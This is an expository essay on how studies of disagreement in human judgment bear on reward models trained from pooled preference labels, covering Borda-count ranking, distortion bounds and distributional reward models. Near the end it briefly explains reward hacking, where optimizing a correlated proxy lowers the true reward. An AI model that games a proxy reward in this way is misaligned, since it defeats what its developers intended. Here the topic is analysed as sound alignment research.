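Experimenters usually gave participants outcome feedback, the correct answer after each case. Todd and Hammond (1965) compared it with cognitive feedback, which describes how a person has been using the cues and how the cues relate to the criterion. Their participants worked alone on eight blocks of 25 cases. Those who saw their own use of each cue next to its actual validity became significantly more accurate than those who saw only the correct answers. People learn little from a correct answer in an unpredictable task, because even a good policy will often produce errors, and an error does not show which cue weight, if any, is wrong.

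Hammond and Brehmer built this idea into POLICY, a computer program meant to help people resolve disagreements. It displayed each person's weights, let people compare and change them, and showed how a change would affect the conflict. But Dhami and Olsson note that nobody had tested whether the program worked.

The best-known application of cognitive feedback to a real dispute followed a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971. Balke, Hammond and Meyer (1973) asked three of the original negotiators from each side to re-enact the negotiations. According to Doherty and colleagues, the negotiators rated 25 possible contracts, drawn at random from 625 combinations of four issues: the contract's length, the wage increase, the number and use of operators, and the number of strikers to be recalled. They also said how much weight they gave each issue and how much they thought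 their counterpart gave it.

The weights participants stated did not closely match their actual ratings. They had known their counterparts for years and were confident they understood them, but they were wrong. Some participants then saw the actual weights on a computer display. Afterward, all participants rated the contracts again and negotiated over them.

Dhami and Olsson cite this study as evidence that cognitive feedback helps resolve conflict faster. The evidence is weak because the study had only three pairs and the strike was already over. A wage negotiation also involves a real clash of interests, so it isn't a clear example of cognitive conflict in Hammond's sense. The finding about the negotiators' poor insight is more convincing because it doesn't depend on whether the feedback worked.

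Later research supports a narrower claim than the early experiments suggested. Dhami and Mumpower report that a 1989 review by William Balzer and colleagues concluded that telling people only about their own judgments improves their accuracy little compared with telling them about the task. A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth reached a similar conclusion. In 1976, Holzworth and Doherty had found that adding cognitive feedback to outcome feedback could make performance worse. The most useful kind of feedback, information about the task, can be given only when there is a known criterion.

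Dhami and Olsson review several studies of how to increase agreement in small groups, which is a separate aim from increasing accuracy. Harmon and Rohrbaugh (1990) found more agreement when all members of a group saw one another's policies. Showing each member only their own policy had no more effect than showing them nothing. Sharing policies also made members' individual judgments more accurate, but not the group's joint judgments. In a 1993 experiment by Sengupta and Te'eni, cognitive feedback made people and groups more consistent, but their policies converged just as much without it.

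In two other studies, the groups received much more than feedback. Harmon (1998) had groups build a shared policy step by step, and they agreed more than groups that discussed the cases in the ordinary way. The benefit seems to have come from the structure of the discussion, not from the computer's feedback. Reagan-Cirincione (1994) gave groups a facilitator and a computer analyst, and the groups became more accurate than their best member, which is rare. Feedback alone, given before the discussion, had not improved the members' accuracy. Together, these studies suggest that describing people's policies helps them be consistent, but helps them agree mainly when they see one another's policies and have a structured way to discuss them.

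### Limits of the laboratory pairs

Most of Brehmer's evidence came from pairs of people who had learned their policies only minutes or hours earlier. In 1969 Leon Rappoport, who had worked with the same experiment, warned that it might be only a laboratory analogy unless differences acquired in ordinary life produced the same results. A trained participant has no reason to care about a cue weight beyond getting the answers right. Someone who has held a view for twenty years may give it up less easily, or at least apply it more consistently.

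McCarthy (1977), in *Some Situational Factors Improving Cognitive Conflict Reduction and Interpersonal Understanding*, tested pairs who already held opposing views. The participants received no correct answers and could choose whether to make a joint judgment. Their disagreement fell considerably after free discussion, and most of this reduction lasted when they made further judgments in private. They also thought they were more alike than they were. Their consistency and the similarity of their policies both rose over the trials, whereas Brehmer had found that consistency fell.

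McCarthy argues that correct answers make participants adapt to the task, and following its rule keeps moving their judgments away from their partner's. Without such answers, they can adapt to each other. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the origin of the policies, the feedback and the rule about joint judgments together, so it cannot show which of these mattered. All the policies were also linear, which makes them easier to learn and apply. Even so, the result suggests that Brehmer's pattern may be partly due to the training and feedback.

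Other evidence fits Brehmer better. Summers and colleagues (1977) asked people with no training about solutions to social problems. The participants' policies were quite similar, but their consistency was lower, which limited how far they agreed. However, the researchers paired the responses at random afterwards, so the participants never tried to resolve their disagreements.

The meaning of the cues may also matter. Hammond and Brehmer found little evidence that a task's subject affected conflict, unlike formal properties such as the correlation between cues. But Druckman (1970), in *Position change in cognitive conflict as a function of the cue-criterion relationship*, found that participants resisted yielding when the difference in their cue weights divided them ideologically. They were more willing to compromise on the issue where their initial positions were closest. Two pairs with the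 same $G$ may therefore differ in how easily they reach agreement, depending on what the weights represent.

These questions stayed open largely because research on cognitive conflict declined. Dhami and Olsson searched for publications up to 2007 that cited Hammond's 1965 article or Brehmer's review. They found 126 from after 1976, but only 17 of these studied cognitive conflict with the lens model. Eight of the 17 appeared between 1977 and 1979, and none appeared after 1999. Three of the eight compared the effects of psychiatric drugs on how patients resolved conflicts, which was not closely related to Hammond's original concern. The decline is hard to dispute, although the search missed work that cited neither article, including some research on negotiation.

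At a 2006 meeting of the Brunswik Society, researchers recalled several reasons why research on cognitive conflict had declined. Many had felt that Hammond and Brehmer had already answered the most interesting questions. The experiments also took a lot of time and required many participants, and later students often lacked the statistical training to use the lens model equation.

Psychologists who study groups turned instead to "task conflict", which they measure with questionnaires. On one widely used scale, members of a work group rate how often they disagree about their work, from "none" to "a lot". The scale is much easier to administer in a real organization, but it cannot separate a difference in policy from inconsistency. It would therefore give the uneven pair and the steady pair in the table above about the same score.

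### Honest and competent experts

Mumpower and Stewart argued in 1996 that experts will disagree even when they are all honest, competent and disinterested, because of the way human judgment works. People tend to suspect instead that some of the experts are incompetent, corrupt or ideologically biased. Dhami and Olsson summarize the causes that Mumpower and Stewart identified. Experts can have different policies because they get poor feedback or none, have incomplete information, or misjudge their own policies. Different policies can also persist because cues are redundant. Experts become less consistent when the task is unpredictable, when they have to use a lot of information, especially in nonlinear ways, and when they are learning something new.

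In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, by contrast, treat such disagreement as noise, which they define as "unwanted variability in judgments". They call inconsistency within one person "occasion noise" and lasting differences in how people judge cases "stable pattern noise". Doherty and colleagues accept the first label but object to the second. In their view, a judgment policy reflects a person's goals, values, training and experience, so a difference between two policies is often an honest difference of opinion that deserves examination.

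Both sides agree that differences in policy are often the largest source of disagreement among professionals. Brehmer found that inconsistency mattered more, but in a very different setting. Brehmer's participants worked together, case after case, and their policies converged, while professionals usually judge cases separately and may never learn how their colleagues would have decided. Raters who work alone labeling AI outputs are in much the same position, so lasting differences in policy may well explain more of their disagreement than they did in Brehmer's experiments.

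The US agency that regulates trucking safety had such a problem in the early 2000s. Its investigators set fines using their best judgment, and companies could pay different amounts for the same violation depending on where it happened and who handled it. At a meeting in 2005, investigators from all regions independently judged the same cases. A team that included a coauthor of the 2021 paper then fitted a policy to each investigator's fines. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed, and saw for the first time that they gave different weights to criteria such as a company's culpability and past conduct. Over several rounds of discussion and field testing, they agreed on a common set of weights, which the agency put into software it distributed to all its federal investigators.

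## What does a reward model trained on pooled labels erase?

Suppose a company hires equal numbers of raters like A, who look only at the evidence, and raters like B, who look only at the reasoning. If one answer has both better evidence and better reasoning, every rater picks it. If one answer has better evidence and the other has better reasoning, the labels split 50:50.

Another company hires raters with no settled policy. Before each comparison, each rater tosses a coin to decide whether to look only at the evidence or only at the reasoning. Their labels are also unanimous when the cues agree and split 50:50 when they conflict. If each record contains one comparison and doesn't identify the rater, the two datasets are statistically identical. No training method can distinguish them, however much data there is, and the standard method will produce the same reward model from both.

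Two labels from the same person would be enough to distinguish the companies. Over two conflicting pairs, A and B each use the same cue both times, while a coin-tosser switches cues half the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a broad class of estimators cannot recover how much raters' preferences vary from anonymous labels, but that linking pairs of labels by the same person makes this possible.

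If 80% of the raters resemble A and 20% resemble B, A's choice gets 80% of the labels on a pair where A and B disagree. A reward model trained on that pair alone would score A's choice 1.39 points higher. The same labels could come from raters who all rely on evidence but mistakenly use the reasoning in one comparison out of five, so the labels don't distinguish the minority's policy from occasional mistakes.

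Developers often keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which hides even the 80:20 ratio. With five raters per pair drawn from this mix, A's choice becomes the label on 94% of conflicts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Not counting ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Reward models scored the two answers about as far apart on these pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label separately.

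### Pooling and the Borda count

A reward model scores many answers at once, so an answer's score depends on more than one pair. The theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues describes the ranking that results. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that favor answer $a$ over answer $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share against all $m$ answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

The theorem states that the fitted reward model scores $a$ higher than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. It assumes that the developer samples all pairs equally often and has unlimited comparisons, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit.

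Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an equation that makes the reason clear. At the best fit, every answer satisfies

$$BC(a) = \lambda\, r(a) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_b \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

where $\lambda$ reflects the size of the penalty. The left side is the answer's actual win rate, and the sum on the right is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. The right side rises with $r(a)$, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

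The answer with the highest Borda count can lose a direct vote against another answer. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Across the pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore has the highest Borda count, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colors. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a tendency to favor consensus candidates and smooth over sharp disagreement. It suggests that bland answers from AI systems may come partly from the loss function, not only from deliberate safety training.

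Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If blue's three supporters claimed to prefer green to red, blue would win 6 comparisons, green 5 and red 4.

An answer's Borda count also equals its average percentile across the raters' own rankings. Suppose there are equal numbers of A and B raters, and the two cues are unrelated and evenly spread from 0 to 10. The medical answer that scores 9 for evidence and 4 for reasoning is at the 90th percentile for A and the 40th for B, which averages 65. The answer that scores 3 and 8 averages 55. The pooled model ranks the first answer higher, although a direct vote between the two is a tie.

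In this case the pooled ranking is the same as ranking by $x_1 + x_2$. It implies a rater who weighs both cues equally, but the company has no such rater. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this kind of implied rater a "mythical user".

When the pool is 80% A and 20% B, the pooled model gives A's percentile four times the weight of B's. Its ranking matches A's in 84% of the cases where A and B disagree. It matches B's in the other 16%, because the answers in those cases differ more than four times as much in reasoning as in evidence.

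Real training doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. Procaccia and colleagues note that an answer written by a language model often appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalize from similar answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. How a developer collects labels may therefore determine whether a reward model ranks red or blue first.

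### How strongly raters care

Researchers often compare the pooled ranking with a ranking by average utility, where an answer's utility is the value a person places on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Random slips might meet this condition, but the differences between A and B do not, because A and B agree about an answer whose evidence and reasoning are equally good and differ most about one with superb evidence and poor reasoning.

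Suppose 80% of raters value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while 20% value X at 0 and Y at 10. Y has the higher average value, 2.0 against 0.8. But each label counts equally, so X gets 80% of the labels and a higher score from the reward model.

If the minority valued Y at only 0.1, Y's average would be 0.02 but the labels would be the same, so the labels cannot show which answer has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these. They illustrate the problem with an AI assistant for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the assistant mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students badly.

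Real raters hesitate over close choices, which gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the majority picks X only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks Y. X's share falls to 58%, but X still wins. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with such hesitation, the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large with just two raters. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes continuously with its value. These are worst cases, and Procaccia and colleagues note that a mixture of raters can sometimes be identifiable when there are enough answers.

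Shirali and colleagues also show how to recover the average when every type of rater labels every pair. If panels of four majority raters and one minority rater compare X and Y, the odds that a unanimous panel chose Y are $e^{10-4}$, or about 400 to 1, because the raters' individual odds multiply. This gives the right answer, but only about one panel in 200 is unanimous. Shirali and colleagues also consider a broad class of losses that train the language model directly. They prove that, with more than three types of rater, any such loss that reliably finds the best result on average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

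One test of the idea used three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs as the average user would. With unanimous labels, the figure was 93.9%.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe the loss of intensity as a change in how much each rater counts. Suppose each rater values answers by a weighted sum of features, and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution. Then the pooled weights are proportional to

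$$\mathbb{E}[\,w(b)\,b\,], \qquad w(b) = \mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

where $b$ is a rater's set of weights and $p$ is the probability that this rater prefers the first answer in a pair. The multiplier $w$ is 0.25 for someone who always tosses a coin and close to zero for someone who rarely hesitates.

Suppose one rater's differences in value between answers have a standard deviation of 1, and a second rater's weights are ten times as large. Their multipliers are about 0.21 and 0.04, so the second rater has only 1.9 times as much influence on the pooled weights. For normally distributed differences, the formula in Aouad and colleagues' paper implies that a rater's influence levels off as the rater's preferences grow stronger, here at about 1.93 times the first rater's influence. The paper itself states that the influence falls to zero.

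Their remedy, the sign estimator, trains the reward model to rank as many labeled pairs correctly as possible, regardless of the size of the gap in scores. It recovers the ranking by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are symmetric, which they are not in the X and Y example.

A test comparing the sign estimator with the standard method used GPT-4o-mini to play 200 personas based on interviews with real people. The personas compared 43,834 pairs of answers. The angle between the learned weights and the true average weights was 63 degrees with the standard method and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The share of pairs ranked differently from the average fell from about 12% to 8%. If the features had been unrelated, an angle of 63 degrees would have meant disagreement on about 35% of pairs. Overlap among the 2,880 features probably explains much of the gap between 35%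 and 12%, just as redundant cues make differences between raters harder to see.

The average isn't obviously the right target either. Averaging assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, which no set of choices can establish. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. When raters are estimating a fact, such as whether a medical answer is sound, a strong preference may only mean that the rater is overconfident.

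### What else disappears, and what survives

Anonymous labels also hide who disagreed. If 20% of the labels favor information about the Pell Grant, they could come from low-income students who need it or from students of all kinds who answered carelessly. A developer would have good reason to act on those labels in the first case and ignore them in the second.

Pooling also hides which preferences go together in one person. Suppose raters are split evenly between wanting strong evidence and wanting clear reasoning, and also between wanting short answers and wanting long ones. In one population, the raters who want evidence also want short answers, while in another they want long ones. If both preferences are equally strong, every comparison among the four kinds of answer splits 50:50 in both populations. A company offering two versions of its assistant would need a short, evidence-based one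 and a long, well-reasoned one for the first population, and a long, evidence-based one and a short, well-reasoned one for the second. The company couldn't tell from the pooled labels which pair to offer.

Pooling labels turns a cue that some raters treat as a requirement into one that other qualities can outweigh. Suppose 80% of raters judge medical answers only by clarity, while 20% rank every answer with a warning about drug interactions above every answer without one, and use clarity to rank the answers within each group. Half of all answers include the warning, and these are no clearer than the others. If an answer's clarity percentile is $c$, written as a fraction, its Borda count is $0.9c$ without the warning and $0.9c + 0.1$ with it. Including the warning raises the score as much as about 11 percentile points of clarity. An answer without the warning can therefore outscore one that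 has it by being 12 points clearer, although 20% of the raters would always rank it lower.

Pooling preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, every rater who ranks $b$ above some third answer also ranks $a$ above it, so $a$ has the higher Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the Borda count respects unanimity but not pairwise majorities, and finds that even unanimity can fail when the score must be a linear function of fixed features.

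Pooling also keeps much of the accuracy gained by averaging, even when the raters are unevenly mixed. If soundness is again $x_1 + x_2$ and the cues are unrelated, the ranking from the 80:20 mix of A and B correlates with soundness at 0.86, compared with 0.71 for either rater alone.

### Near-duplicate answers

The Borda count depends on which answers are in the dataset. In the color example, blue would beat red by three votes to two if green were absent. Everyone ranks green just below red, like a slightly worse copy of it. Each such copy gives red an extra win in everyone's ranking, but gives blue one only in the three rankings that put blue above red.

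Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding copies of answers, even approximate ones, can change the scores that standard reward learning produces. In their demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original answers scored romance highest. After the researchers added near-duplicates, art scored highest, although the raters' preferences had not changed.

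Their solution is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Near-duplicates then split the weight of one region. With this weighting, the average scores for the three topics barely changed when the researchers added the duplicates.

The study was designed to demonstrate the problem, so it does not show how often duplicates matter in practice. The method also assumes that answers with similar numerical representations have similar value to every rater, which could be badly wrong for two medical answers that differ only in a dose. The weights correct for an unbalanced set of answers, but they do not restore information about who preferred what.

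The ranking can change even without exact or near copies. Shirali and colleagues estimated the preferences of political groups on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions, sampling the possible answers at different rates could change their Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change which answer came first. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough. The ranking depends on the sampling rates even with unlimited labels.

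### Restoring each rater's scale

When raters give scores instead of making comparisons, pooling also hides how each rater uses the scale. One rater may give a decent answer 80 out of 100 and another 55. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, corrects for this after training, without changing the reward model. It fits a straight line for each rater that converts the reward model's score into the score that rater would give. The slope shows how widely the rater spreads scores, and the offset shows how lenient the rater is.

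A line based on a few ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each rater's slope and offset toward the average. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is how much raters truly differ and $V$ is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. If the two are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own value and the average. With more ratings, $V$ shrinks and the rater's own value counts for more.

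Raj tested the method on 1,394 people who had scored AI answers from 0 to 100 in the public dataset PRISM. The typical prediction error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each person, and 23.33 with the adjusted lines, which is 8.58% lower than with the shared line. On a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66%. Correcting only the offset reduced the error on PRISM by 7.46%, so most of the gain came from allowing for differences in leniency.

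The method doesn't recover judgment policies, because a line with a positive slope cannot change the order of two answers. The share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 68.34%. Raters A and B would still get the same ranking of medical answers, but on different scales. The method began to help once a rater had given about five ratings. It improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%, and Raj notes that people with few ratings and unusual scales risk being pulled too far toward the average. In a separate test on four other base models, it made predictions of coherence ratings much worse on two.

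### How far pooling can fall short of the average

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage by distortion, which is the best average utility that any choice of answers could achieve, divided by the average utility that a training method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half the average utility they could have had. The bounds on distortion describe the worst case over all possible populations.

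They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Without any limit on how far training can change the language model, standard reward learning picks the answer with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

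If each person contributes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee less than the expression inside the large brackets.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest guarantee possible for any method | Upper limit for standard pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

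The bounds get worse as people choose more reliably, because consistent choices carry less information about intensity. The proof of the lower bound uses a population whose labels split evenly between every pair of answers. Suppose about 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, the minority chooses the special answer 99% of the time and the majority, who care little, choose it 38% of the time, so overall it wins half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another, so the labels don't show which answer is special. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but a method that has only these labels must guess, and with many answers it will usually miss the special one.

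Standard training also penalizes drifting too far from the starting model, which can increase the distortion. Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. Most comparisons in these cases involve one popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. To fit those comparisons well, the reward model gives inaccurate scores to two other answers that raters seldom compared directly. The penalty means training can hardly raise the chance of the popular answer, so the language model is left with the two inaccurately scored ones.

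An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a vote. It achieves the lowest guarantee in the table, with or without a limit on drift, but it uses the same anonymous labels and cannot do better. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies utilities that are linear in a fixed set of features. Its bounds depend on the number of features, not the number of answers, so adding duplicates does not weaken them.

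Measured losses have been much smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They trained on a single comparison drawn from each person's ratings and used other people's ratings to measure the results. Among six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age and coffee expertise, they measured the distortion for whichever group fared worst. It averaged 1.28 for Nash learning on pooled labels and 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. A method that was given each person's group memberships, and could vary the coffee accordingly, reduced it to 1.08.

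In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The worst group's distortion was 1.36 with pooled Nash learning and 1.07 with the group-based method. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups in both tests partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, which probably favored their method. They prove that when group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences, no method can guarantee less distortion than the limit for anonymous labels.

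## When do the erased differences change what an AI system does?

A pooled reward model can score ordinary answers well and still fail on the answers that training produces. Which cues the scores depend on hardly matters as long as the cues are correlated, but training a language model to get high scores can break that correlation.

### How optimization separates cues

Suppose again that the evidence and reasoning in medical answers each have mean 0 and variance 1 and correlate at 0.8. Pooling equal numbers of A and B raters ranks answers by $x_1 + x_2$. One answer has strong evidence but poor reasoning, with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = -1$, while another has 1.5 on both cues. The first answer gets the higher pooled score, 4 to 3. Rater A also prefers the first answer, but rater B prefers the second because it scores 1.5 on reasoning and the first scores −1.

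Whether the pooled choice is wrong depends on what an answer needs to be sound. If strong evidence can make up for unclear reasoning, the first answer is better. If an answer needs both strong evidence and clear reasoning, its soundness is closer to the lower of the two cues, and the second answer is better. Ordinary labels can't show which is true, because the sum of the cues and the lower cue correlate at 0.98 and rank about 94% of ordinary pairs the same way. The 6-point gap between the cues in the first answer is more than nine standard deviations from the average, so raters have almost certainly never seen an answer like it.

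The simplest form of optimization is best-of-$n$ selection, in which the system writes $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. The winning answers all have high totals, so their totals vary less than those of ordinary answers, but the gap between an answer's two cues varies just as much. With $n = 16$, the correlation between the cues falls from 0.8 to about 0.45 among the winners. A and B would agree on which answer is better in about 65% of pairs of winning answers, compared with 80% of ordinary pairs.

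Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes how the language model writes. If adding citations is easier than improving the reasoning, the model can raise its score just by adding citations. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a failure of this kind, in which a proxy reward correlates with the true reward in ordinary behavior, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was before. In a traffic example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes, but a system trained to maximize average speed did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. Training that produced answers like the one with 5 and −1 would be reward hacking if soundness depends on the lower cue, and a success if it depends on their sum.

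Whether a reward adds up two cues or requires both can also affect training even when everyone knows that both are necessary. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the additive reward sometimes taught it only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. The additive reward did better in some other cases.

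### Helpfulness and harmlessness

In a 2023 paper on hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest of two answers, and for the other half they had chosen the more harmless one. When one reward model is trained on both halves, its training data doesn't include which instruction the rater was following.

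The researchers trained one reward model on each half of the dataset and a third on the whole. They gave each model pairs of answers to adversarial prompts, which people write to trick a system into responding harmfully. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer. They also measured how often each model picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts.

| Labels used for training | Preferred the unsafe answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
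|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On harmless prompts, the combined model was only 4.4 percentage points less accurate than the helpfulness model. On adversarial prompts, where the unsafe answer is often the more helpful one, it ranked the unsafe answer higher a quarter of the time. The harmlessness model was much safer but no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so it could not have replaced the combined model.

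The study measured only which answers the reward models scored higher, and did not train a chatbot with those models. The raters' choices differed because they had different instructions, so the results show what pooling can do to a known difference, but not how often raters with the same instructions differ this much.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

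$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that divides raters gets a large $\sigma$, which moves the probability closer to 0.5. A second, categorical version gives each answer a probability for every score on a fixed scale, so its distribution can have two peaks.

The spread also provides a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

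$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The method attributes the rest to hidden context. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. For the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower $r^2$ when the conflicting labels were combined, but a single value is hard to interpret, since 0.53 was the value for the combined labels in one version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the other.

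Raters can use different cues and still produce a high $r^2$. If the method recovered the exact scores of equal numbers of A and B raters, $r^2$ would be $(1 + \rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the cues. With a correlation of 0.8, $r^2$ would be 0.9 even though A and B raters share no cue. It would fall to 0.5 if the cues were uncorrelated. A developer who measures $r^2$ on ordinary answers may therefore underestimate how much raters will disagree after training.

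The researchers also used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. They scored each answer by its 0.01 quantile, the value its score has only a 1% chance of falling below. For example, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a 0.01 quantile of −2.7. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 0.01 quantile of −0.2, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

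With this scoring, the categorical model preferred the unsafe answer on 13.4% of the adversarial prompts, down from 32.1% when it scored answers by their mean. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The other version's rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, but it lost 2 points of accuracy. The standard combined model's rate was 25.1%, so the gain over standard training was smaller than these drops.

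Using a low quantile is close to judging an answer by the rater who likes it least. Some proposals for pluralistic alignment do the latter directly. In the medical example, a low quantile would favor the answer that scores 1.5 on both cues, which would be a mistake if strong evidence can make up for unclear reasoning.

We can't tell from the spread why labels conflict. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split on a pair can come from raters who choose at random, from two groups with firm and opposite preferences, or from raters who have no preference but must choose. Scoring by a low quantile penalizes an answer in all three cases.

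Asking each rater twice identifies the two camps, just as a second label distinguished A and B from the coin-tossers. Distinguishing raters who choose at random from raters who have no preference requires letting them decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove these results for a single pair of answers and confirm them only on simulated data.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons also do not fix the scale of the spread. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. This does not affect $r^2$ or the order of the quantiles, but it means that the spreads of two separately trained models are not comparable. To fix the scale, the paper adds two coarse labels to each answer, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. In tests on four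 datasets with divided labels, this improved both best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning. But the extra labels came from other reward models and AI raters, which have their own cue weights.

### Reward models that match on test data

Even reward models trained on identical labels can behave very differently under optimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a language model on general text, varying only the random seed. They then trained each copy five times on the same preference labels, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. For the largest models on a helpfulness task, accuracy on held-out labels averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

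Yet two reward models that came from different copies chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. On a summarization task, they disagreed even more after reinforcement learning had trained a language model on one reward model's scores, especially when the penalty on drift was weak. Eisenstein and colleagues call the reward models underspecified, meaning that the labels fit many models that differ outside the labeled data. The flat maximum leaves human raters' weights similarly underspecified. The reward models differed because of random seeds, not raters, so the study does not measure the harm from pooling. It does show that a reward model's accuracy on test data reveals little about what it will favor later.

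One natural remedy is to combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble. On the summarization task, best-of-64 selection with a single reward model produced summaries that beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models from different copies raised this to 90%, and averaging five from the same copy raised it to 87.3%. As with human raters, averaging reward models helps more when they make different mistakes.

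All the members shared some mistakes. After reinforcement learning on the helpfulness task, about half of the answers used lists. In the training data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers did, so there was no sign that raters preferred lists. On the summarization task, the summaries doubled in length, although raters had only slightly preferred longer ones.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging $n$ reward models reduces the harm from their errors at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, if the errors cancel out on average. They don't cancel out if the raters all favor lists or all ignore the same cue. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, including rewards that nobody has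 trained.

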